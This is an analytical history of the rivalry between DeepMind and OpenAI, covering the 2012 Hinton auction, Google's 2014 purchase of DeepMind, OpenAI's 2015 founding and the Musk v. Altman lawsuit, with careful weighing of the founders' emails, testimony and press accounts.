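# The DeepMind–OpenAI Rivalry and the Origins of the Frontier AI Race

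## The two labs, the claim and the evidence for it

DeepMind and OpenAI are artificial intelligence laboratories whose rivalry runs through the history of the field from 2014 onwards. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 and merged it with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in San Francisco in December 2015. Its founders feared what Google and DeepMind would do with advanced AI. OpenAI later added a for-profit company and released ChatGPT. Ortutay reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026) that it was valued at $852 billion by April 2026.

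Seven people matter most to the story:

- Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, was DeepMind's first chief executive.
- Mustafa Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work and later went to Microsoft to lead AI there.
- Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was its chief executive when it bought DeepMind.
- Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave OpenAI most of its early money and left its board in February 2018.
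- Sam Altman was head of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, when he proposed the new laboratory to Musk. He later became OpenAI's chief executive.
- Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, recruited OpenAI's first staff.
- Ilya Sutskever left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist.

Both laboratories declared the same goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's draft charter, which Altman sent to Musk in April 2018, defined AGI slightly differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work" (Habryka, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, 2024). Under this definition, the test was work people pay for, done with little supervision.

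A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Developers train and run these models using processing power, called compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Compute is so expensive that access to it largely determines who can take part.

Two companies competing to build similar products are in a race only if each goes faster, or takes less care, because it expects the other to get there first. Release dates and spending figures therefore cannot establish a race without evidence of what people believed about their rivals.

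### The claim, and three kinds of distrust

The claim is that distrust between founders and between laboratories, more than competition between states, started the race to build the most capable AI. The best-known alternative is the geopolitical account, in which developers must hurry because another country, usually China, will otherwise lead. One less dramatic explanation is that the technology may have become promising enough, and the expected profits large enough, that several companies would have pursued it whatever their founders thought of one another.

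"Distrust" is a loose word for at least three different fears.

The best documented fear is that one person or company will control AGI alone, and with it have power over everyone else. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The danger here is a system that works perfectly and obeys its owner. The fear also applied within OpenAI. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that for the same reason they objected to a company structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

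The fear about carelessness is that a developer who means well, or well enough, will do too little work on safety and lose control of what it has built. Brockman had this in mind in January 2018 when he wrote to Musk urging more effort on safety at OpenAI "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions", and added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He did not name the institutions.

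Another fear is about values, specifically that the people running a rival laboratory may not much care whether humans survive. It rests on a quarrel between Musk and Page in which, by Musk's account, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. None of the founders' messages in Habryka's archive mentions the quarrel. It comes up only in the readers' comments below them, which cite an interview Musk gave to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. One reader thinks OpenAI would never have launched without Musk's fear of Page. Another doubts this and guesses that Musk would have found some other fault with the competition, because ambitious people tend to believe they should do the most important thing themselves.

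These fears call for different remedies. Someone who fears that one company will control AGI has a reason to want a second laboratory, but someone who fears carelessness should hesitate to found one, since a new competitor may leave everyone less time to be careful. If the trouble is Page's values, who runs the laboratories matters more than how many there are.

### Four questions

The claim also runs together several questions that may have different answers.

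1. What started the race? This concerns the decision in 2015 to set up a second laboratory with the same goal as DeepMind.
2. What set its pace? Distrust might explain why people entered and still explain little about how fast they went. Sutskever told his colleagues in June 2017 that the smallest computing cluster with which a laboratory could compete had grown ten to a hundred times larger. A change like that would push up spending even among friends.
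3. What multiplied the racers? Two laboratories became many, and later founders may have had motives of their own, including distrust of OpenAI.
4. What justified the race in public? The reasons that companies give to legislators and newspapers can differ from the reasons on which they acted. The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted for OpenAI's launch speak of benefiting humanity and name no rival, though in the same week Altman was writing to Musk about DeepMind's plans to "go to war".

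Distrust could be the right answer to the first question but a poor answer to the second. Similarly, China could be the main public argument for speed even if it had nothing to do with starting the race.

### What would count as evidence

The dates count against the geopolitical account of how the race started, because a motive cannot explain a decision that came before it. Altman suggested to Musk in May 2015 that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop AI first. The earliest message in Habryka's archive about China's ambitions in AI dates from July 2017. This order has no bearing on how the race developed after it started.

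Motives stated in private deserve more weight than those stated in public, but a private message can also be a sales pitch. Altman wanted Musk's support in 2015, and if he already knew how Musk felt about Google, his remark about Google is at least as much evidence of Musk's fears as of his own.

Actions are better evidence when the people taking them have something to lose. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not. According to Ortutay, he put in about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. The promise is weak evidence of how much he feared DeepMind, and the money he paid is stronger evidence. Brockman and Sutskever's objection to Musk's control was hard to fake because they risked losing his funding by sending it. They sent it to him at 2:08 p.m., and at 2:17 he replied that he would stop paying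 until they made a firm commitment to stay.

The claim that distrust started the race implies that without it there would have been no race, or a later or slower one. Nobody can observe that world, so counterfactual evidence is the hardest to find. Researchers can still ask who else had the money, staff and reasons to do what OpenAI did, and what the participants themselves expected. In his first message to Musk, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If he was right, the founding of OpenAI changed who took part and when, and perhaps how carefully, but others would have pursued AGI anyway.

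### Musk v. Altman

A lawsuit made much of the private record public. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He sought the removal of both men and up to $134 billion in what he called ill-gotten gains, The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). He also sued Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit structure so long as he controlled it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit xAI, the AI company Musk had launched in 2023.

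The case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed. The jury was advisory, so the final decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she agreed and dismissed the case on 18 May. Fortune (2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, and the verdict form published by The Decoder shows that they answered only questions about the deadline.

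Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argued in a statement carried in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* that letting the verdict stand would set "a precedent to loot charities". The judge had suggested that an appeal would be hard to win. Six months later the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), still described the May verdict as a defeat for Musk and mentioned no ruling on appeal. The article was about the next trial, due before a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, in which Musk's companies allege that OpenAI conspired with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026. The case will probably add little on why anyone founded OpenAI, since it concerns the chatbot market.

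The judgment in Musk v. Altman therefore settles nothing about the founders' motives. The judge also excluded the risk of human extinction from the trial, which removed most of the argument about whose AI would have been safe. The two sides had little reason to dispute the point most relevant here, that Google was the opponent to beat, because it was useful to both of them. Musk says he supported OpenAI because he feared Page, and OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind. Google was not a party to the case.

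### How far to trust the record

The lawsuit's lasting value is in its documents. Habryka combined messages from the court file with others that OpenAI published on its blog in March and December 2024, and marked the source of each. The wording is reliable because he checked every message after transcribing them with AI. He also restored a missing email after a reader noticed the gap.

The selection of messages can favor one side. OpenAI chose to publish a message from September 2017 in which Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and one from December 2018 in which he warned that it needed billions of dollars a year. Both help OpenAI answer the charge that it betrayed a donor who wanted a charity. The court file includes Altman's assurance, also from September 2017, that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", which helps Musk's case.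 Remarks about DeepMind often appear in exchanges on other subjects. Musk's line about one mind ruling the world, for instance, comes from a reply about salaries, which makes it more believable than a statement he prepared for an audience.

The archive's gaps matter more than its slant. It has no messages from inside DeepMind, so DeepMind's plans appear only as its competitors heard of or imagined them. In December 2015 Altman "just got word" that DeepMind would make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. In January 2018 Brockman asserted that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Neither man gave a source. Redactions hide other passages, including the name of the man who, in Musk's opinion in December 2018, held humanity's future in his hands. The founders also kept some subjects out of writing. That same month Altman offered to discuss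 fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email". The absence of a topic from the archive, such as China before July 2017, is therefore only modest evidence that nobody talked about it.

The trial witnesses spoke under oath and faced hostile questioning, which strengthens their testimony as evidence, but they were describing events a decade old with a great deal of money at stake. On 29 April 2026, Ortutay reported, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed Musk about emails from before the founding that discussed a standard for-profit company. Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me", and agreed that OpenAI was formed as a nonprofit only after the judge stepped in. He testified that his early enthusiasm had turned to doubt, and that only in late 2022 did he come to believe his co-founders were betraying their promise. A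 text he sent Altman in October 2022, calling OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch", supports that date. However, he filed his suit in 2024 under a three-year time limit, so he also had a legal reason to date his discovery late.

Books and long magazine articles fill some of the gaps, particularly on DeepMind's side, but they rely on interviews with people who by then knew how things had turned out and had reputations to protect. When a later recollection conflicts with a message from the time, the message is more reliable. For some episodes, including Page's remark to Musk, no such message exists, and how far the account can be trusted depends largely on who is recalling it and what had happened between the two men since.

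## The contest to buy DeepMind, 2012 to 2014

### The Hinton auction

In December 2012, four companies tried to buy DNNresearch, a start-up with three employees and no products. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had set it up with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. In the autumn of 2012, the three had published a paper on a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain that learns from examples. It recognised objects in photographs more accurately than had seemed possible.

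In *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, Metz (2021) traced the sale to an email from Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese internet company Baidu. Yu wrote to Hinton days after the paper appeared, and a Baidu vice president then offered $12 million to hire the three men for a few years. Hinton asked if he could look for other offers first, and Baidu agreed. He then created the company because he and his students realised that large firms would pay far more for an acquisition than for a few new hires. He ran the auction by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe during an annual AI conference. After each bid, the other companies had an hour to raise it by at least $1 million.

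The bidders for Hinton's company were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. DeepMind's part stayed secret the longest. Asked in 2017 who had bid, Hinton mentioned confidentiality agreements with the other three but not with DeepMind, which Metz named in 2021. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site that draws on a biography of Hassabis, lists the same four bidders. Its author works at a Chinese AI laboratory and calls the piece mostly gossip, so its details need some caution, including the claim that DeepMind bid $10 million when it had raised only $12 million in total.

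DeepMind offered shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Microsoft left, came back and left again. Metz first wrote that Microsoft gave up for good at about $22 million, but *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a later New York Times article that cites auction documents, reports that it rejoined at $37 million. In both accounts, Baidu and Google were the last two bidders. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still climbing, because he wanted to work at Google.

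Metz likened the auction to a starting gun. The auction shows that big companies were competing hard for AI researchers before DeepMind had a rival laboratory. The competition was also international from the beginning, since a Chinese company made the first offer and stayed in the bidding until the end. This gives some support to the view that the race would have happened anyway.

The auction is much weaker support for the geopolitical account. In Metz's telling, nobody worried about which country would lead. Yu had guessed that Hinton would choose an American company, and he was content that the bidding had shown his superiors how much the technology mattered. Hinton also didn't tell the bidders who they were bidding against. They could guess (Microsoft complained beforehand that Google might read bids sent to Hinton's Gmail account), but they were bidding mainly on what they thought three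 researchers were worth. DeepMind was the only one of the four bidders founded to build AGI.

The hiring continued through 2013. Google completed its purchase of Hinton's company in March, Facebook hired the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun in December to run a research centre, and by January 2014 Amazon had opened a laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore (Braun, 2014).

### DeepMind's money and Musk's stake

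Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, he changed his mind when he saw how much large companies would pay for talent.

DeepMind had never had much money by their standards. Its first major investor was Peter Thiel, who had made his fortune at PayPal. Hassabis prepared for a year to meet him, and in 2010 won his attention at a party by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and, Huxiu reported, received nearly half the company. By late 2012 Thiel did not want to invest more. He found the company too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. In 2013 DeepMind raised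 $25 million, including $13.6 million through Solina Chau, who was investing for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. The $25 million was little more than half of what Google paid for Hinton and two students.

Musk had invested by then. He met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference run by Thiel's fund and invited him to the SpaceX factory. Isaacson (2023) recounts their conversation in the canteen in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation ended life on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then put $5 million into DeepMind, in Isaacson's words "as a way to monitor what it was doing".

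This motive is plausible, though Isaacson published it eleven years later, when Musk was publicly attacking OpenAI and about to compete with it. In its favour, Musk was breaking his own informal rule against investing in companies he did not run. The stake let him watch DeepMind but gave him no power to stop a sale. The *Complaint* in the lawsuit he filed in February 2024 (Musk, 2024) describes his meeting with Hassabis, the alarm he felt afterwards and then his talks with Page, but omits the stake.

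Those talks may have helped bring about the sale that Musk later tried to prevent. Isaacson wrote that Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after the SpaceX visit, and according to the review of Mallaby's book, Musk's boasting about the investment may have prompted Google's interest. Other accounts explain Google's interest differently. Huxiu reported that Page learned of Hassabis from Hinton, who rated him very highly. Metz and colleagues reported that Page wanted to buy DeepMind after he saw its software playing Atari video games, which it had taught itself to do.

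### When Page called Musk a speciesist

The best-known explanation for Musk's distrust of Google is an argument at one of his birthday parties. Page described a future in which people would merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page thought this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and that machine consciousness would be worth as much as human consciousness. He called Musk a speciesist, and Musk agreed, saying he was pro-human.

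The accounts agree fairly well on what the two men said, but not on when they said it. Musk has given two dates, one in his complaint and another on the witness stand in April 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk also testified that OpenAI exists because of the insult.

| Account | When and where | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
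| Isaacson, September 2023 | Musk's 2013 birthday party, Napa Valley, California | Long access to Musk |
| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Musk's 44th birthday party, July 2015, Napa Valley | More than 80 interviews, two of them with guests at the party |
| Musk's complaint, February 2024 | 2013, no place given | Wording taken partly from Isaacson |
| Musk's testimony, April 2026, in Roytburg | A meeting in 2015 | Musk's memory, under oath |

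The later date is much better supported. Isaacson's version conflicts with a passage in his own book, quoted by the blogger Greenspun (2023), in which Musk celebrates his birthday in June 2013 at a rented castle in Tarrytown, New York. The complaint is not independent evidence for 2013, because it presents Isaacson's narration as a direct quotation of Musk's warning to Page.

Musk and Page also seem to have stayed friends too long for a decisive break in 2013. According to Fortune (2023), Page said in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Musk recruited Sutskever to OpenAI in 2015, and he testified that Page refused to speak to him ever again after that, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Page's own account is missing, and he did not immediately respond to a request for comment for Business Insider's *Musk once tried to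 stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023).

Isaacson may have confused two parties. This is a guess, but it would explain why a conversation from 2015 was dated to 2013. Huxiu reported that Page first met Hassabis at one of Musk's birthday parties, where Page took him for a walk and asked why he did not use Google's resources if his real aim was AGI. That must have happened before Google bought DeepMind, so an earlier party probably does belong in DeepMind's history.

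If the quarrel took place in July 2015, it came eighteen months after Google bought DeepMind, so it cannot explain why Musk invested in the company or tried to keep it from Google. It also came two months after Altman first wrote to Musk about getting someone other than Google to develop AI first, so Musk's claim about why OpenAI exists is at best an exaggeration.

Musk distrusted Page's judgement about AI before the party. In *Elon Musk*, a biography published in May 2015, the journalist Vance recalled a dinner at which Musk worried aloud that Page might be building robots capable of destroying mankind. Musk called Page a close friend and thought he meant well, but feared that he "could produce something evil by accident". When Musk tried to stop the sale in late 2013, he spoke about who would control AI. The fear that Page did not mind if humans died out is hard to find in anything written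 before the summer of 2015, although Isaacson described Page dismissing Musk's warnings in many late-night conversations before then. Musk called the insult "the last straw", which suggests that he had been unhappy with Page for some time.

### The rival bids and Google's terms

Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012, according to three people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. Hassabis and his co-founders set two conditions. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI it produced.

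Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not accept the conditions. Mallaby gives a different explanation for why they turned him down, though both could be true. At a dinner at his home, Zuckerberg told Hassabis how enthusiastic he was about AI. Hassabis suspected opportunism, so he brought up virtual reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not understand how much more important AI was. Zuckerberg then recruited LeCun and let him keep his professorship at New York University.

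Musk heard about Google's plan to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013, roughly a year after Google first showed interest. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money for a rival offer. According to Isaacson, they left a party in Los Angeles and spent an hour in an upstairs closet trying to persuade Hassabis over Skype. Musk argued that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

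Musk's offer was late and vague, and Business Insider reported that it never reached DeepMind's board. According to Huxiu, Musk suggested Tesla or SpaceX as the buyer and promised that they would supply the computing power and research money Hassabis wanted. Thiel was no longer willing to put in more money, so a reviewer of Mallaby's book thought it doubtful that Musk could raise enough. The reviewer also found conflicting accounts of whether Musk or Google promised DeepMind more freedom.

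Google accepted both conditions. It also let DeepMind stay in London, gave it unusual autonomy, and promised it plenty of compute and money for research. Google's commitments proved hard to enforce. The safety board met only once, and DeepMind's leaders later spent years seeking more independence.

Google confirmed to the news site Re/code in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, but declined to give a price. Re/code reported $400 million on 26 January, as quoted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014). Business Insider later gave $500 million, and both Metz and colleagues and Huxiu gave $650 million. With no official figure, each outlet relied on its own sources, who may have counted different things, such as payments that depended on staff staying. Some of the gap could also come from confusing pounds with dollars, because £400 million was worth about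 $660 million that month. The $650 million figure is probably the best, since it comes from the most thorough reporting.

### Why DeepMind sold

Google bought DeepMind largely for its people, according to Re/code's sources, who also said that Page had led the deal himself. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told MIT Technology Review that there were only about 50 experts in deep learning (the use of large neural networks) in the world, and that about a dozen of them were among DeepMind's staff of about 50. He thought this was the main reason Google bought the company.

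The prices fit his explanation. Google paid almost $15 million for each member of Hinton's company. DeepMind cost about $13 million per employee if the price was $650 million, or about $8 million if it was $400 million. Google was therefore paying roughly what the auction had shown such researchers to be worth. It had good commercial reasons to keep a dozen scarce researchers away from Facebook, and could have bought DeepMind without fearing anyone's AGI.

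According to the review of Mallaby's book, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. He was also tired of raising money from investors who wanted repeated proof of DeepMind's worth. The reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent laboratory could raise the money, though with difficulty. Hassabis had no such example in 2013. An investor had lost interest, and his best offer in an auction had been far too small.

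Hassabis's worries about safety had been a reason to stay independent, but the need for money outweighed them. They still affected the terms of the sale. The founders turned down a larger payout from Facebook, which suggests that they took the two conditions seriously, but the evidence is ambiguous because Hassabis also had a low opinion of Zuckerberg's commitment to AGI. Hassabis also hoped to make AI safer by gathering the best researchers into one team, something like the Manhattan Project. Google already employed Hinton and Sutskever, so he could see joining it as a step in that direction.

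Musk, whose bid failed, was the most fearful. DeepMind would very probably have gone to Google even if he had never called, but his fear had some basis. If Bengio's estimate was right, Google had bought about a quarter of the world's deep learning experts at once, on top of Hinton's group. Ordinary competition for staff had produced the concentration of power that Musk and Altman later gave as their reason for founding OpenAI.

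It is harder to say how much of Musk's hostility was fear and how much was disappointment at losing. He was unhappy even though he made a profit on his shares. Mallaby dates Musk's dislike of Hassabis to 2014, after DeepMind had rejected him. In his complaint, Musk argued that AGI was especially dangerous in the hands of "a closed, for-profit company like Google". But if Huxiu's account of his offer is right, he proposed in 2013 that DeepMind go to another for-profit company, which he ran. He could have made that offer because he sincerely distrusted Page and trusted himself, or simply because he wanted DeepMind.

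After losing DeepMind to Google, Zuckerberg had a new laboratory at Facebook by the end of 2013, before Google had announced the purchase and two years before Musk helped found OpenAI. Unlike Musk, Zuckerberg had no known fear of what Google would do with AGI.

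## How OpenAI was founded against Google, 2015

### Altman's proposal

By 2015, Google owned DeepMind and Zuckerberg had an AI laboratory inside Facebook. On the evening of 25 May, Altman emailed Musk to suggest starting one outside the big companies. He had concluded that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

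Altman thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. Bengio estimated that about a quarter of them worked at DeepMind. If he was right, Altman could hardly hire many without taking some from Google.

He did not explain what was wrong with Google. He came closest in a longer message on 24 June, which described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment". He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", which suggests he feared that one company would control AGI alone. He also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", but he did not accuse Google of neglecting it.

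The plan for running the laboratory fitted poorly with the aim of spreading power widely. Altman proposed a five-person board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Altman thought whoever ran the research team should probably not be on the board. He proposed starting with seven to ten researchers in a spare building in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters.

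Altman and Musk had also discussed another response to the danger, a public letter in favour of regulating AI, but they chose to put their own laboratory first. Altman advised holding the letter back until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it, and he offered to leave Musk's name off.

Musk answered that night, "Agree on all." The better-supported date for his quarrel with Page is July, after he had accepted the plan. The quarrel may have made him more determined, but the laboratory was already his and Altman's project.

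### DeepMind's safety board meets at SpaceX

DeepMind's founders had made an independent oversight board a condition of selling to Google. The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, reported that Page attended with his fellow Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt. Reid Hoffman, who had worked with Musk at PayPal and later co-founded LinkedIn, also attended, as did Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival.

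DeepMind's founders told the board that they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned of an explosion of disinformation, and of so many lost jobs that the public would blame Google. He thought Google would have to share its wealth and provide a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page argued that AI would create more jobs than it took away.

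DeepMind's founders had wanted the board to oversee AGI, but the reported disagreement was over jobs and Google's money. Google owned DeepMind outright, and three of Google's most senior figures were at the meeting, free to ignore the complaints they heard. Musk hosted the meeting but had no say in what DeepMind did next.

The board never met again. One likely reason is that by December two people who had attended, Musk and Hoffman, were backing a competitor, and DeepMind would have been foolish to brief them again.

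Hassabis saw this as a betrayal. According to a passage of Mallaby's history quoted in *Book review*, DeepMind had invited the two men in good faith, and they "used what they had heard to double-cross him". OpenAI also spoiled his hope of gathering the best researchers into one team. To people who shared that hope, a second laboratory was a danger even if its founders meant well, and Mallaby compares its arrival, as they saw it, to the serpent's in Eden.

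The dates support only part of Hassabis's complaint. Musk hosted the meeting seven weeks after agreeing to help govern a project to build "the first general AI". He had a serious conflict of interest, and the published emails contain no sign that he disclosed it. But Altman's first email came eleven weeks before the meeting, so Musk did not get the idea from what he heard that day, and the board's failure cannot have been the original reason for founding OpenAI.

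The meeting could still have affected what followed. Altman did not name Hoffman in his June plan, but Hoffman was among OpenAI's donors in December. What he heard in August may have helped persuade him to donate, though no published message connects the two. Musk had now watched Google's leaders dismiss concerns that he shared, which would have made competing with Google look better than pressuring it from outside.

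### The dinner in Menlo Park and the fight for Sutskever

That summer Musk and Altman had dinner with several researchers in a private room at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Brockman wrote on his blog that the dinner was in August, and Metz and colleagues put it a few weeks after Musk's birthday party in July. Neither gives the day, so the dinner may have come before or after the meeting at SpaceX. Sutskever attended, as did Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI to help found its rival Anthropic.

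Brockman had not come because of Google. According to Lopatto's (2026) trial notes, he testified that when he was leaving Stripe, he told Altman he was thinking about "doing an AI thing", and Altman replied that he was too. On his blog, Brockman recalled that all the guests brought their own ideas, but that Musk and Altman had "a crisp vision" of safe AI built for humanity's benefit. At least some of the founders, then, wanted to work on AI before anyone presented Google to them as a threat. Distrust of Google better explains Musk's involvement and the project's urgency than it explains Brockman's wish to join.

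After the dinner, Altman and Brockman began to gather a team, but they had no one with the technical vision to lead the research. They wanted Sutskever, one of the two students who had come to Google with Hinton. Musk called him "the most crucial recruit" in pre-trial testimony in September 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Musk said that Sutskever changed his mind several times, while Page, Brin and Hassabis "did everything they could" to keep him.

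Google offered Sutskever $6 million a year, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The standard salary in OpenAI's first offer letters was $175,000. Sutskever may have earned more, since Brockman later listed him as a special case, but he clearly gave up a great deal. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified in May 2026, but nobody could have counted on that when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give him.

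Sutskever, who would become OpenAI's chief scientist, hesitated over the power of its main donor, Musk, as well as over money. In text messages to Brockman that Lopatto reported from the trial, he worried that Musk might spend half a day a week with them and make the work "very stressful". Since Musk would be paying for the laboratory, Sutskever added, "itll be hard to stop it".

Musk said that Sutskever's decision "ended the friendship with Larry Page" and that Page had not spoken to him since. *Ego, fear and money* reports instead that the two stopped speaking soon after the party in July. Both versions could be partly true, since Page still came to Musk's offices in August and the friendship may have cooled before it ended. Outsiders did not notice for some time, and in 2016 Fortune listed the pair among business leaders who were secretly best friends, according to *At his OpenAI trial,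 Musk relitigates an old friendship*. If Musk's account is right, the final break was a result of founding OpenAI rather than a cause.

### A billion dollars, to avoid sounding hopeless

By 20 November Altman had changed his plan for the board. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were no longer part of it, and none of them was named as a donor at the launch. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would be the directors of a nonprofit called YC AI and would elect two outsiders to join them. Altman also wanted the bylaws and the researchers' contracts to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. On paper this was a stronger safeguard than DeepMind's, because the directors would control the organisation they were supposed to restrain.

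Musk objected that the laboratory should be independent of Y Combinator. He also thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would "probably" be better, because paying people partly in Y Combinator stock confused their incentives. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to support its argument that Musk had never insisted on a pure charity. The exchange is also evidence of his priorities in 2015, since he had just helped to plan an alternative to Google and was flexible about whether it should be a business.

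Two days later Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Musk replied that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google or Facebook was spending, and he raised the figure to $1 billion. In his message, he did not tie the new figure to an estimate of what the research would cost. He included Facebook in the comparison although its leaders had shown little interest in AGI.

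The $1 billion that OpenAI announced is poor evidence that a spending race began in 2015. Musk told Brockman to announce that sum because he thought OpenAI had to look like a serious competitor before anyone good would join. The founders wrote in the announcement that they expected to use only "a tiny fraction" of it over the next few years. Musk himself gave $38 million, less than 4% of the total. He testified in 2026 that this was his contribution "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The qualification has some justification, because Altman had wanted him from the start partly for his value in recruiting.

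### The counteroffers of 11 December

OpenAI launched on Friday 11 December 2015, during the week of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), which MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) called the biggest technical conference in AI. Many of the people OpenAI wanted to hire were there, along with the companies trying to keep them.

On the morning of the announcement, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to give all of OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk first asked whether Sutskever, their research director, had given "a solid yes". Altman replied that Sutskever was "committed committed" and had just given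 his word.

Altman reported that the recruits were in high spirits and telling him to "bring on the deepmind offers". Once the news was out, Musk wrote to the team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well". He urged them to think hard about who else should join and to look for brilliant students who had not yet made a breakthrough.

In February 2016, Brockman told Musk by email that OpenAI had raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch. In return, it asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. He also listed what other companies were paying or offering. The table compares his figures with Google's offer to Sutskever.

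| Researcher | Employer | Pay or offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding team | OpenAI | $275,000, plus 0.25% of Y Combinator stock |
| "John", presumably John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 in total, perhaps negotiable to $300,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google Brain | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook | About $1.25 million, a verbal offer |
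| Several people | Apple | $550,000, probably plus stock |
| Ilya Sutskever | Google | $6 million |

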